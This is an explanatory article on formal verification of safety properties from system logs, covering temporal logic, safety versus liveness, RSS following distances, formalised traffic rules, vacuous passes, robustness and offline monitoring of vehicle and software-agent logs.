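# Formal verification of safety properties from the logs of autonomous systems: what can and cannot be proven

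## Logs, safety properties and four claims a log might support

Formal verification from logs uses mathematical logic to decide whether a system's log meets a precisely stated requirement. Autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and software agents all record logs as they operate. An engineer or accident investigator can later turn a requirement, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, into a logical formula and have a program evaluate it on the log. The result is as exact as any other calculation, but conclusions drawn from it about the system or its surroundings depend on assumptions that the calculation does not check.

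The work belongs to runtime verification, a branch of computer science. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field by its central task of checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. Much of the field's vocabulary predates today's autonomous systems and applies to them with little change.

For example, a delivery vehicle logs the gap in metres between itself and the nearest person ahead, ten times a second (10 Hz). The requirement is that this gap never falls below 5 m.

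### Logs and runs

A log can hold whatever a program can observe and write down. For a car that parks itself, the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) page *Runtime Monitoring* lists the positions, speeds and directions of the other moving objects in the parking zone, and the car's own position, speed and turning angle. Some such entries are close to raw sensor readings. Others are estimates, such as a pedestrian's position, which software has to work out from camera images or radar echoes. Many vehicle logs also include commands to the brakes and steering. For a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses what to do next, the counterpart to a steering command is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, for example to delete a file or send a payment.

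Regulators have started to demand such records. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that follows vehicle regulation. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require automated vehicles to carry a data storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight. The record need not be continuous. An amendment proposed in April 2026 would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), so the required images from an hour-long drive might cover only fourteen seconds.

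Logs come in two mathematical forms. The first is a sequence of events. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues count any observation about the system as an event and model a log as a finite sequence of events, or of sets of events where several can occur together. A tool-call log fits this form. The order of events doesn't show how much time passed between them, so most practical logs add a timestamp to each entry.

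The other form is the sampled signal, which suits the delivery vehicle. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a software library for checking the behaviour of robots and similar machines, represents a signal as a finite list of pairs $(t_0, v_0), \ldots, (t_n, v_n)$ of times and values. The list can be read in discrete time, where only the sampled instants exist, or in dense time, where the signal has a value at every real-numbered moment. In dense time, the library holds each value constant until the next sample. Under this convention, a gap of 6.1 m logged at 3.0 s is still 6.1 m at 3.07 s, even though no measurement was taken then.

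A run, by contrast, is what the system and its surroundings actually did. Leucker and Schallhart treat it as a possibly infinite sequence of states or actions, of which an observer only ever has a finite prefix. The log also omits some of what happened within that prefix. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), formalize this by representing each moment of a run as the set of basic propositions true at that moment, then deleting those the observer cannot access. For example, if $e$ stands for an internal error that no sensor registers, the run $\{p\}\{p,e\}\{r\}$ leaves the record $\{p\}\{p\}\{r\}$, which a run without any error could also have left.

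Bollig's observation function deletes facts but never falsifies them. A real log can also be wrong, because the logged gap may differ from the true gap or the perception software may have missed the person. Both count as perception error.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements differ in what a finite log can show about them, and the most important distinction here is between safety and liveness properties. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) drew this distinction for programs made of several processes running at once. A safety property requires that something will not happen, such as the vehicle's gap falling below 5 m. A liveness property requires that something must happen, such as the parcel eventually reaching its address.

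Lamport's definitions were informal. By his own account in Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he made safety rigorous in 1984, and a year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, did the same for liveness. Their paper models an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences, namely those that comply. Write $S^\omega$ for the infinite sequences, $S^*$ for the finite ones, and $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if and only if

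$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\; \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0\;\; \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

In words: if an execution breaks the requirement, there is a point by which it has already done so, and no continuation $\beta$ can make up for it. Alpern and Schneider's word for such a bad thing is "irremediable". If the vehicle once comes within 4.9 m of a person, the rest of the drive may be exemplary and the requirement remains broken. For liveness the condition runs the other way:

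$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\;\; \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. A log that ends with the parcel still on board therefore cannot refute "the parcel eventually arrives", however long the log is.

Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement makes it a safety property. If the requirement is "the parcel arrives within two hours", a record of two hours without a delivery shows that it has failed. Engineers who want a requirement they can refute from a log will usually do well to replace "eventually" with a time limit.

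Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the vehicle keeps 5 m from people until it has parked", understood to include that it does park, forbids a close approach before parking, which is safety, and requires the vehicle to park at some point, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let $L$ be the set of all executions except those in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then $\bar{P} \cap L = P$, so it remains to show that $L$ is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite prefix would have no continuation in $L$, so all its continuations would lie in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Removing them from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts the choice of $\bar{P}$.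 For any requirement, then, a finite log can refute only the safety part.

### The temporal operators

To check a requirement by machine, we need a language that can express order and time. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977, and its descendants are still the usual choice. A formula is built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a single moment, such as gap ≥ 5. It combines them with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and uses a few temporal operators to specify when they hold. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

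| Operator | Symbol | True at a given moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (globally) | G φ, also □ φ | φ holds now and at every later moment | G(gap ≥ 5) |
| eventually (finally) | F φ, also ◇ φ | φ holds now or at some later moment | F(delivered) |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that | (gap ≥ 5) U parked |
| historically | H φ | φ holds now and held at every earlier moment | H(gap ≥ 5) |
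| once | O φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier moment | O(approved) |
| since | φ S ψ | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held ever since | (speed ≤ 1) S person_seen |

Two of the six operators, until and since, are enough to define the other four. Yamaguchi and colleagues define F φ as "true U φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ always holds if ¬φ never does. Once and historically are defined from since in the same way.

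The delivery vehicle's requirement is the simplest formula, G(gap ≥ 5). *FixDrive* (2025), a paper on repairing autonomous vehicles' driving behaviour, uses the same form for a speed limit, □(speed < 60). Past operators are useful for rules about permission. G(delete → O approved) requires an approval before or at the same time as every deletion, and each deletion can be judged without waiting for later entries.

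An interval attached to an operator limits the span of time the operator covers. For example, the formula G((req ≥ 3) → F<sub>[0,5]</sub>(gnt ≥ 3)), from *RTAMT*, requires that whenever a request signal is at least 3, a grant signal is at least 3 at some point within the next five time units. *Efficient Large-scale Trace Checking Using MapReduce* (Bersani, Bianculli and colleagues, 2015) uses an interval in a property of a university's homework system. Once a student opens an assignment, the student can write or modify an answer until a professor revokes access, which must happen within a week. If the log's timestamps are in milliseconds, the interval is (0, 604 800 000].

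Formulas about the next entry need more care, because whether they hold can depend on which events the logging software records. Suppose a traffic light must turn red directly after green. Bartocci and colleagues point out that the sequence "green, pedestrian button pressed, red" fails this requirement if the formula looks only at the next event, even though the light changed directly from green to red.

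### Checking a log, monitoring, testing and model checking

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a record, and its answer is called a verdict. Monitoring is offline when the entire record is available before evaluation starts, for example in a log file (*Monitoring in the Dark*, 2025). Bersani and colleagues call this trace checking, "a post-mortem technique". An online monitor works while the system is still running and may be able to prevent harm, but it has to keep pace with the system and evaluate an incomplete record. An offline monitor can read the file backwards or several times, but it finds violations too late to stop them.

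A tester chooses inputs to provoke failures and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Someone checking a log has only the situations that occurred, which is why Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing. If nobody stepped in front of the delivery vehicle that day, its log contains no evidence of how it would have reacted.

A model checker takes a mathematical model of the system and checks whether every execution of the model satisfies the formula, while log checking tests a single sequence. In formal language theory, model checking is an inclusion problem (whether one set of sequences lies inside another), and log checking is a membership problem (whether a given sequence belongs to a set). Leucker and Schallhart note that inclusion is PSPACE-complete for properties expressed as nondeterministic finite automata, which means that no known method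 solves it in polynomial time. Membership is NLOGSPACE-complete and much easier.

Model checking covers every run, but its result holds only for the model. Somebody has to write down how the vehicle, its learned components and the people around it can behave, and no precise description of this kind exists for a city pavement. Bollig adds that a model with deliberate gaps may contain executions that could never occur in reality, so the model checker can report a violation that the real system could never produce. A log comes from the real machine in its real surroundings, but it covers only a single run.

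### Four claims

When someone reports that "the log shows the vehicle was safe", the sentence can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The log satisfies the formula.
2. The run behind the log satisfied it, over the period that the log covers.
3. The run will go on satisfying it after the log ends.
4. The system satisfies it on every run, or on a new run with a stated probability.

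The first claim can be checked by computation and requires little more than a correct monitor. Extending it from the log to the run requires assuming that the logged values match the world to within a known error, and that nothing relevant to the formula happened between samples or outside the sensors' view.

Extending the claim to the rest of the run requires an assumption about what can happen next, such as a limit on how fast the vehicle and nearby people can approach each other. A few formulas need no such assumption. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a requirement that nothing bad happen before an initialisation routine has run. Once the routine has run without incident, later events can't change the verdict. G(gap ≥ 5) does need an assumption, since the next sample could always violate it. Monitorability concerns whether a definite verdict remains possible at all. Even if the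 vehicle has passed through the same logged state many times, the log alone can't establish what will happen next, because it records only some of the variables that determine the system's behaviour.

Extending a claim to all runs requires either a model that provably covers every run or a set of recorded runs that is representative of future ones. A single log provides neither, so AIT warns that analyzing individual traces cannot on its own give confidence that a system is correct. The probabilistic version of the fourth claim does not entail the third, because a vehicle that keeps its distance on 99.9% of trips may still fail to do so today.

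A log that shows a violation can settle more of the claims in the list than a log that shows compliance. If the log shows a gap of 4.9 m and the measurement was accurate, the system violated the requirement on that run, and nothing later in the run can change that. That single log also disproves the claim that the requirement holds on every run.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's log stops before the vehicle finishes its round, and the smallest gap it records is 5.8 m, against a limit of 5 m. Which of the four claims does this log prove, and what would it take to prove the others?

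## Writing a safety requirement as a formula over logged quantities

The delivery vehicle's log satisfies G(gap ≥ 5), because its smallest recorded gap is 5.8 m. But the operator presumably wanted something broader, such as not endangering people, which the formula covers only in part. It has no term for speed. A vehicle that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop from 2 m/s and 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so a 5 m limit is generous at the lower speed and far too small at the higher one. The formula also doesn't account for anyone beside or behind the vehicle, since the log records only the nearest person ahead.

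A better formula would make the required gap depend on speed. Researchers have written such formulas for road traffic, and for many other traffic rules. Each time, they had to make several decisions that the rule's original wording left open.

### The minimum following distance

A driver should leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) expressed this rule mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They present it as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose acts could harm others.

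Under RSS, the distance between two cars driving in the same direction is safe if the rear car avoids a collision in the following worst case. The front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and then brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until it stops. With $v_r$ and $v_f$ for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe distance is

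$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{max,accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+ .$$

The first term is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed before it reacts. The second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates throughout that time. The third is the distance it then needs to brake to a standstill from its new speed, $v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}}$. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car moves that much further ahead before it stops. The bracket with the plus sign replaces a negative result with zero.

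Comparing where the two cars stop is enough, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is therefore slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Take a rear car at 20 m/s, a front car at 15 m/s, a response time of 1 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and front braking of up to 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², then

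$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{15^2}{16} \approx 67.4 \text{ m}.$$

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls from 60.5 m to 40.3 m and $d_{\min}$ is about 47.3 m. If the log shows a gap of 55 m, the same measurements violate G(gap ≥ $d_{\min}$) under the first braking value and satisfy it under the second. The verdict changes at about 5.0 m/s².

We can't tell from the log which value is right. The rear car's minimum braking is a commitment about its own behavior, but the front car's maximum braking is a guess, because the rear car has no way of knowing it, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. A cautious engineer could set that maximum very high. But as it grows without limit, the required distance rises from 67.4 m to 81.5 m, the same as for a stationary car ahead, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should fix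 the values, since they define what a driver may assume about other people.

A gap below $d_{\min}$ is not in itself a breach of RSS, because another car may just have cut in. The model classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a response. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for the time $\rho$, after which it must brake by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ for as long as the danger lasts. The braking part can be written as

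$$G\big(H_{[0,\rho]}(\text{gap} < d_{\min}) \rightarrow (\text{braking} \ge a_{\text{min,brake}} \lor v_r = 0)\big).$$

A log can violate G(gap ≥ $d_{\min}$) and still satisfy this formula. An engineer collecting close calls would want the simpler formula, and an investigator asking who was at fault would want the one about the response.

### From legal text to formula

Traffic law contains many more requirements, most of them less precise than a following distance. One reason for the vagueness, according to Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, is that courts have to decide cases even when evidence is missing. They first collect the relevant statutes and court decisions, then restate each rule in precise ordinary language that a lawyer can review. Next they define the predicates the rule needs, and finally they write the formula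 in metric temporal logic (MTL), a temporal logic with timed operators.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, put German rules for dual carriageways into the form G(premise → conclusion). The premise describes when the rule applies, and each exception enters it as a negated condition. Consider the rule that drivers may overtake only on the left. German courts have held that passing a vehicle already counts as overtaking, so the conclusion forbids a car to go from behind another, along its right side, to a position in front. The exceptions for special lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas give the premise

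¬diverging_lane ∧ ¬acceleration_lane ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬built_up ∨ motorway).

Each of these words still needs a definition that a program can evaluate. Sometimes a court has supplied one. The law requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster, and a ruling about trucks set the minimum difference at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues applied that figure to cars too because they had no other. They found no usable value for dense traffic, so they defined a vehicle as being in dense traffic if eight or more others are within 20 m of it.

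Maierhofer and colleagues formalised the same rule from the same German statute, but with different definitions. They permit passing on the right when the vehicle on the left is in a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion, which they define as at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane driving at no more than 60, 30 or 10 km/h respectively. The passing car must also be less than 20 km/h faster than the vehicle it passes. So if a car passes a stationary queue on the right at 30 km/h, with eight vehicles within 20 m, its log satisfies the formula by Esterle and colleagues but violates the one by Maierhofer and colleagues.

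Writing a rule as a formula can also lose the difference between a permission and a duty. *ROMAN* (2026), a paper on testing automated driving systems, reproduces a formula for a clause of Chinese traffic law about turning right at a red light. If the light is red, the car is turning right, no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and the stop line or junction is near, the formula requires the car to exceed a set speed at some point within a time window. If the clause only allows drivers to turn, the formula has turned a permission into a duty, and a driver who waits for green violates the formula. Deontic logic can keep the two apart because it has separate operators for obligation and permission. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, lists deontic logic among the early approaches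 to encoding traffic law.

### Recorded driving checked against the formulas

A program can check the formulas against any recording that contains the quantities they use. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles from highD, a set of drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Each vehicle was recorded for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
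| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic flow | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| Do not turn round or reverse | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.56% |

More than 900 vehicles therefore broke the safe-distance rule, although the formula was lenient in two ways. It exempts the driver for three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in. It also requires less distance. Its safe-distance calculation has the same structure as the RSS formula but leaves out acceleration during the reaction time, sets that time at 0.3 s, and assumes braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. For the two cars in the worked example, the minimum is 15.3 m, compared with 67.4 m or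 47.3 m above. Many more drivers would presumably have failed under RSS with the parameters from that example.

Esterle and colleagues checked their rules on one German and one Chinese merging scene from INTERACTION, a public dataset of dense traffic. Drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8% of the time in the German scene and about 4% in the Chinese one. These shares of time are not directly comparable with the 37% of vehicles that failed on highD, because that study counted a vehicle as non-compliant after a single violation. The two studies also used different reaction times, 0.3 s and 1 s. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study and attributed the difference to including a reaction time in the safe distance.

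Anyone reporting a violation rate therefore needs to state its parameters and the unit of counting. Some researchers replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of conformity. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) used the Waymo Open Motion dataset to derive a distribution of degrees of conformity with speed limits and safety distances, reasoning that people routinely deviate slightly from these rules.

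### Rules that never applied

The implication "if p then q" means "not p, or q", so a log in which p never occurs satisfies G(p → q) vacuously. For example, the emergency-lane rule applies only in congestion and slow-moving traffic, neither of which occurred in the highD recordings, so its score of 100% does not show whether these drivers would have cleared a lane. The other two scores of 100% are more informative, because the recordings show that nobody stopped, turned round or reversed.

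Vacuous passes can also inflate a compliance rate that looks realistic. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff checked two German intersections in the inD dataset and found that about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule. Most of the recorded vehicles never pass the stop sign, so they satisfied the rule automatically. Suppose that 80 of 100 vehicles never reach the sign and 10 of the other 20 fail to stop. The compliance rate is then 90%, even though half of the drivers who had to stop did not.

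One remedy is to count only the time during which the premise was true. Esterle and colleagues calculated violation rates both this way and over the full recording. Their rule on safe lane changes applies only at the instant of a lane change, so violations make up almost none of the full recording, even though roughly one lane change in four breaks the rule.

For a single log, the simplest safeguard is to check F p as well, which shows whether the premise p ever occurred. This also catches some mistakes in the formula. For example, if a rule for "speed > 50" was meant in kilometres per hour but the log stores speed in metres per second, the rule applies only above 180 km/h, and a city vehicle will satisfy it every day because the premise never holds.

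### Conflicting rules and priorities

Two reasonable formulas can conflict. German law gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way over traffic joining it, but also requires drivers to let others merge in turn where a lane ends. Esterle and colleagues consider these rules contradictory because the law doesn't declare the second an exception to the first. They note that drivers often share the blame for accidents during such merges. A log of such an accident could show a violation by either driver, depending on which formula the investigator applies.

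It is better to find such conflicts before anyone relies on the formulas. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes translating rules from the UK Highway Code into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and running several automata in parallel to find where the rules conflict.

Other conflicts come from circumstances. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit on which most people drive at 80. An automated car can obey the limit or keep pace with the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. If every rule is a formula that must hold, breaking any of them is a failure, and the verdict is the same for a minor breach as for a serious one.

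Rulebooks address this by ranking the rules. Each rule is a function $r$ that assigns to a run a number of zero or more, where zero means full compliance and larger numbers mean worse violations. The measure can differ between rules. A rule against collisions, for example, can use the energy transferred. A priority relation orders the rules by importance, but may leave some pairs unranked. A run $x$ is at least as good as a run $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $r(x) > r(y)$, there is a higher-priority rule $r'$ that $x$ violates less, $r'(x) < r'(y)$.

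Suppose an obstacle blocks a lane. In run $x$ the car crosses a solid line by half a metre and hits nothing. In run $y$ it stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, $x$ is strictly better, because it does worse on the line but better on the higher-ranked rule. If neither rule ranks above the other, as might be the case for damage to property and harm to animals, two runs can be incomparable when each does better on one of the rules. This cannot happen under a strict order of priority, such as the one used by the motion planner in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026).

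Rulebooks suit finished logs because the original formalism evaluates a run only after it ends, when everyone's movements are known. However, a rulebook compares several runs, whereas a log contains only one. The log can show that the car crossed the line by half a metre. To show that crossing was the best available choice, an investigator also needs alternative runs, which have to come from a model or a simulation.

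### Quantities that the log lacks

Many legal terms refer to causes, intentions or possibilities, which sensors don't record. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a driver who has to give way must not proceed if this might force others to brake or swerve abruptly. In their intersection rules, Maierhofer and colleagues made the causal part measurable by counting one vehicle as causing another to brake if the second is at most 15 m behind the first and slowing by at least 1 m/s². This is a sensible substitute, but a following driver who brakes for a dog would also meet the condition.

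The yellow-light rule applies only to a car that could have stopped before the intersection without braking harder than 4 m/s². The log doesn't record whether the car could have stopped, but we can calculate this from the car's logged speed and position and an assumed braking limit.

Intentions are sometimes easier to recover. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, formalised Chinese traffic rules and found that recorded movements often don't show whether a move into the right-hand lane is simply a lane change or is intended as an overtake on the right. Their monitor therefore also reads the decisions of the car's planning software, which an automated vehicle can log but a drone filming from above cannot record. Engineers would benefit from writing the formulas before deciding what the vehicle has to record.

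### Whether the formula is the right one

A pass from a monitor establishes that the log satisfies the formula. How much that shows about safety depends on the formula's adequacy, meaning how well it captures what people wanted from the requirement. The intersection rules by Maierhofer and colleagues leave out pedestrians and cyclists, so a car could satisfy all five and still run over a cyclist. With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim only for a car that never causes an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can't stop them from driving into it.

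No calculation on a log can prove that a formula matches the intended safety requirement, because nobody has written that intention down precisely. But there are ways to catch a bad formula.

One way to check a formula is to prove that it has the consequence people want. For RSS, the proof is an induction over time. Before a rear car can hit the car in front, the gap must fall below $d_{\min}$. At that moment, by the definition of $d_{\min}$, the prescribed response still prevents a collision. The response continues until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and then the argument repeats. The proof assumes that cars never roll backwards and that the front car never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states such results as formal theorems for cars driving in the same direction and towards each other. It treats the two situations separately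 because it assumes that a car has to stop and change gear to get from one to the other.

The logical language may also need checking. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) introduce a logic that describes a road as a grid and has operators for the cells in front, behind, left and right. They list formulas that must always hold, such as one stating that moving forward then right leads to the same cell as moving right then forward, and others that a reader might expect to hold but that do not. This tests whether the operators mean what they seem to mean, but it can't show that any particular traffic rule is well written.

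Recorded driving also provides evidence about whether a formula is right. Esterle and colleagues reason that if nearly everyone violates a rule, the formula is probably wrong. Their evaluation revealed errors in their predicates, which they corrected. A moderate violation rate is harder to interpret. When a formula classifies drivers as too close 8% of the time, they may be tailgating or the formula may be too strict, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Lawyers can help by reviewing the thresholds and the plain-language version of each rule, which Maierhofer and colleagues write for this reason.

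Recordings also miss rare situations, so Maierhofer and colleagues built test scenarios by hand for every intersection rule, including one in which a car runs a red light. Whoever builds a scenario knows the correct verdict in advance and can compare it with the monitor's. Borderline cases are especially useful. For example, the legal text for the stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way but gives no duration, while the formula requires a standstill of three seconds with the stop line less than a metre ahead. A driver who waits five seconds 1.5 m short of the line and then drives across it has arguably obeyed the sign, but the formula counts this as a violation.

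## Computing the verdict on a finished log

Once the formula, its semantics and the log are fixed, the verdict follows by calculation, and every correct monitor returns the same one. By contrast, lawyers could argue over whether a driver who waits 1.5 m short of the stop line has obeyed the sign.

### Evaluating a formula event by event

A monitor can evaluate the smallest parts of a formula first and then combine them. Suppose a software agent needs a person's approval to delete files. After each request for approval, it must delete nothing until the approval arrives:

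$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow (\neg\text{delete}\; U\; \text{approved})).$$

The agent's log contains five events: a request, a read, an approval, a deletion and a second request. The monitor fills in a table with one row per subformula and one column per event, writing 1 where the subformula is true and 0 where it is false.

| Subformula | 1: request | 2: read | 3: approved | 4: delete | 5: request |
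|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| approved | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬delete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬delete U approved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| request → (¬delete U approved) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| G(request → (¬delete U approved)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows come straight from the log. Until depends on later events, so the monitor fills in its row from right to left. If $u_i$ is the entry for event $i$, then

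$$u_i = \text{approved}_i \lor (\neg\text{delete}_i \land u_{i+1}), \qquad u_6 = 0.$$

Event 5 gets a 0 because the log ends there without an approval of the second request. Event 4 gets a 0 because the agent deletes something. Event 3 gets a 1 because of the approval, and events 2 and 1 then get a 1 because neither is a deletion. The monitor also fills in the last row from right to left. An entry in that row is 1 only if the implication holds at that event and at all later ones, so the implication's single 0, under event 5, makes the whole row 0. The verdict on the log is the last row's entry under event 1, which is 0, so the log violates the property.

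Yet the agent never deleted anything without approval. The formula fails because the second request is still open when the log ends, and "until" requires the approval to arrive. Setting $u_6$ to 1 instead gives the operator "weak until", which drops that requirement. The entry under event 5 then becomes 1, and the log satisfies the formula. *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (Xie and Hallé, 2020) uses the stricter convention, while other monitors would treat the open request as inconclusive. Anyone who reports a verdict should therefore say which convention the monitor uses at the end of the log.

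Each entry takes a fixed number of steps to compute, so the running time is proportional to the number of events times the number of subformulas. If the delivery vehicle logs its gap ten times a second for half an hour, the table has 18,000 columns. With ten subformulas, it has 180,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can fill in almost instantly.

Many processors can share the work, even though the entries in a row depend on their neighbours. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) unrolls the formula over the log into a Boolean circuit and proves that the problem is in the class NC. With polynomially many processors, problems in NC can be solved in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. The exact complexity was still open according to *On the Complexity of Temporal-Logic Path Checking* (2013).

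### Robustness

For measured signals, a monitor can also calculate by how much the log satisfies or violates the formula. This number is the robustness, ρ. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) defines it for signal temporal logic (STL), which applies timed operators to real-valued signals. For a sampled signal $x$, the main rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(x \ge c,\, i) &= x_i - c \\
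\rho(\neg\varphi,\, i) &= -\rho(\varphi, i) \\
\rho(\varphi \land \psi,\, i) &= \min(\rho(\varphi,i),\, \rho(\psi,i)) \\
\rho(\varphi \lor \psi,\, i) &= \max(\rho(\varphi,i),\, \rho(\psi,i)) \\
\rho(G\,\varphi,\, i) &= \min_{j \ge i} \rho(\varphi, j) \\
\rho(F\,\varphi,\, i) &= \max_{j \ge i} \rho(\varphi, j).
\end{aligned}$$

"Always" takes the minimum value over the log because its condition must hold at every moment, while "eventually" takes the maximum because its condition must hold at least once. A positive result means the log satisfies the formula, and a negative result means the log violates it. Zero does not determine the verdict, since a gap of exactly 5 m gives zero for both gap ≥ 5, which it satisfies, and gap > 5, which it violates.

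Suppose the delivery vehicle's samples around its closest approach to a person are 7.4, 6.1, 5.8, 6.6 and 9.0 m. Subtracting the 5 m limit gives margins of 2.4, 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 and 4.0 m. The smallest margin in the whole log is 0.8 m, which is the robustness of G(gap ≥ 5).

If every logged gap were wrong by less than 0.8 m, each margin would change by less than 0.8 m, so the smallest margin would stay positive and the verdict would be the same. The same argument holds for larger formulas, because taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges an error.

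A predicate can enlarge an error in the logged data. In the RSS example from the previous section, the gap is 55 m and the required distance is 67.4 m, so the margin is −12.4 m. If the rear car was travelling at 20.5 m/s when the log recorded 20 m/s, the required distance rises by about 3.3 m. To find how much error the verdict tolerates, an engineer has to trace the error through the predicate's formula.

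Robustness values also depend on the choice of units. A log with a gap margin of 0.8 m and a speed margin of 0.3 m/s has a robustness of 0.3 for the two requirements together. If the engineer converts speeds to kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 1.1 and the robustness 0.8. The sign stays the same, but ranking logs by these combined values makes little sense unless the engineer first scales the margins to comparable sizes.

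A rule that never applied can still score highly. The robustness of p → q is the larger of −ρ(p) and ρ(q), where ρ denotes robustness. For example, suppose a rule requires a minimum gap only above 50 m/s. At 10 m/s the premise is false by a margin of 40, so the rule scores at least 40 however small the gap is.

Evaluating a timed operator such as G<sub>[0,5]</sub> requires the minimum over a moving window. Searching the whole window again for every sample is slow when the window is long. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives a faster procedure for maxima, and the same idea works for minima. The monitor keeps a list of candidates for the minimum. When it reads a gap of 6.1 m after one of 7.4 m, it deletes the 7.4 because the newer sample is smaller and will stay in the window longer. Each sample enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the total work grows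 in proportion to the length of the log.

### Data values and time windows

So far each predicate has been simply true or false at a given event. Many rules about software also need to match values between events. Suppose that every payment above 1,000 needs an approval for the same invoice within the previous 60 minutes:

$$G\; \forall i, a.\; \big(\text{pay}(i,a) \land a > 1000\big) \rightarrow O_{[0,60]}\, \text{approve}(i).$$

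| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | approve(17) |
| 20 | pay(17, 1500) |
| 70 | approve(18) |
| 90 | pay(17, 2000) |

A propositional monitor that records only "a payment" and "an approval" would accept the payment at minute 90 because there was an approval 20 minutes earlier. But that approval was for invoice 18, and the approval for invoice 17 has expired.

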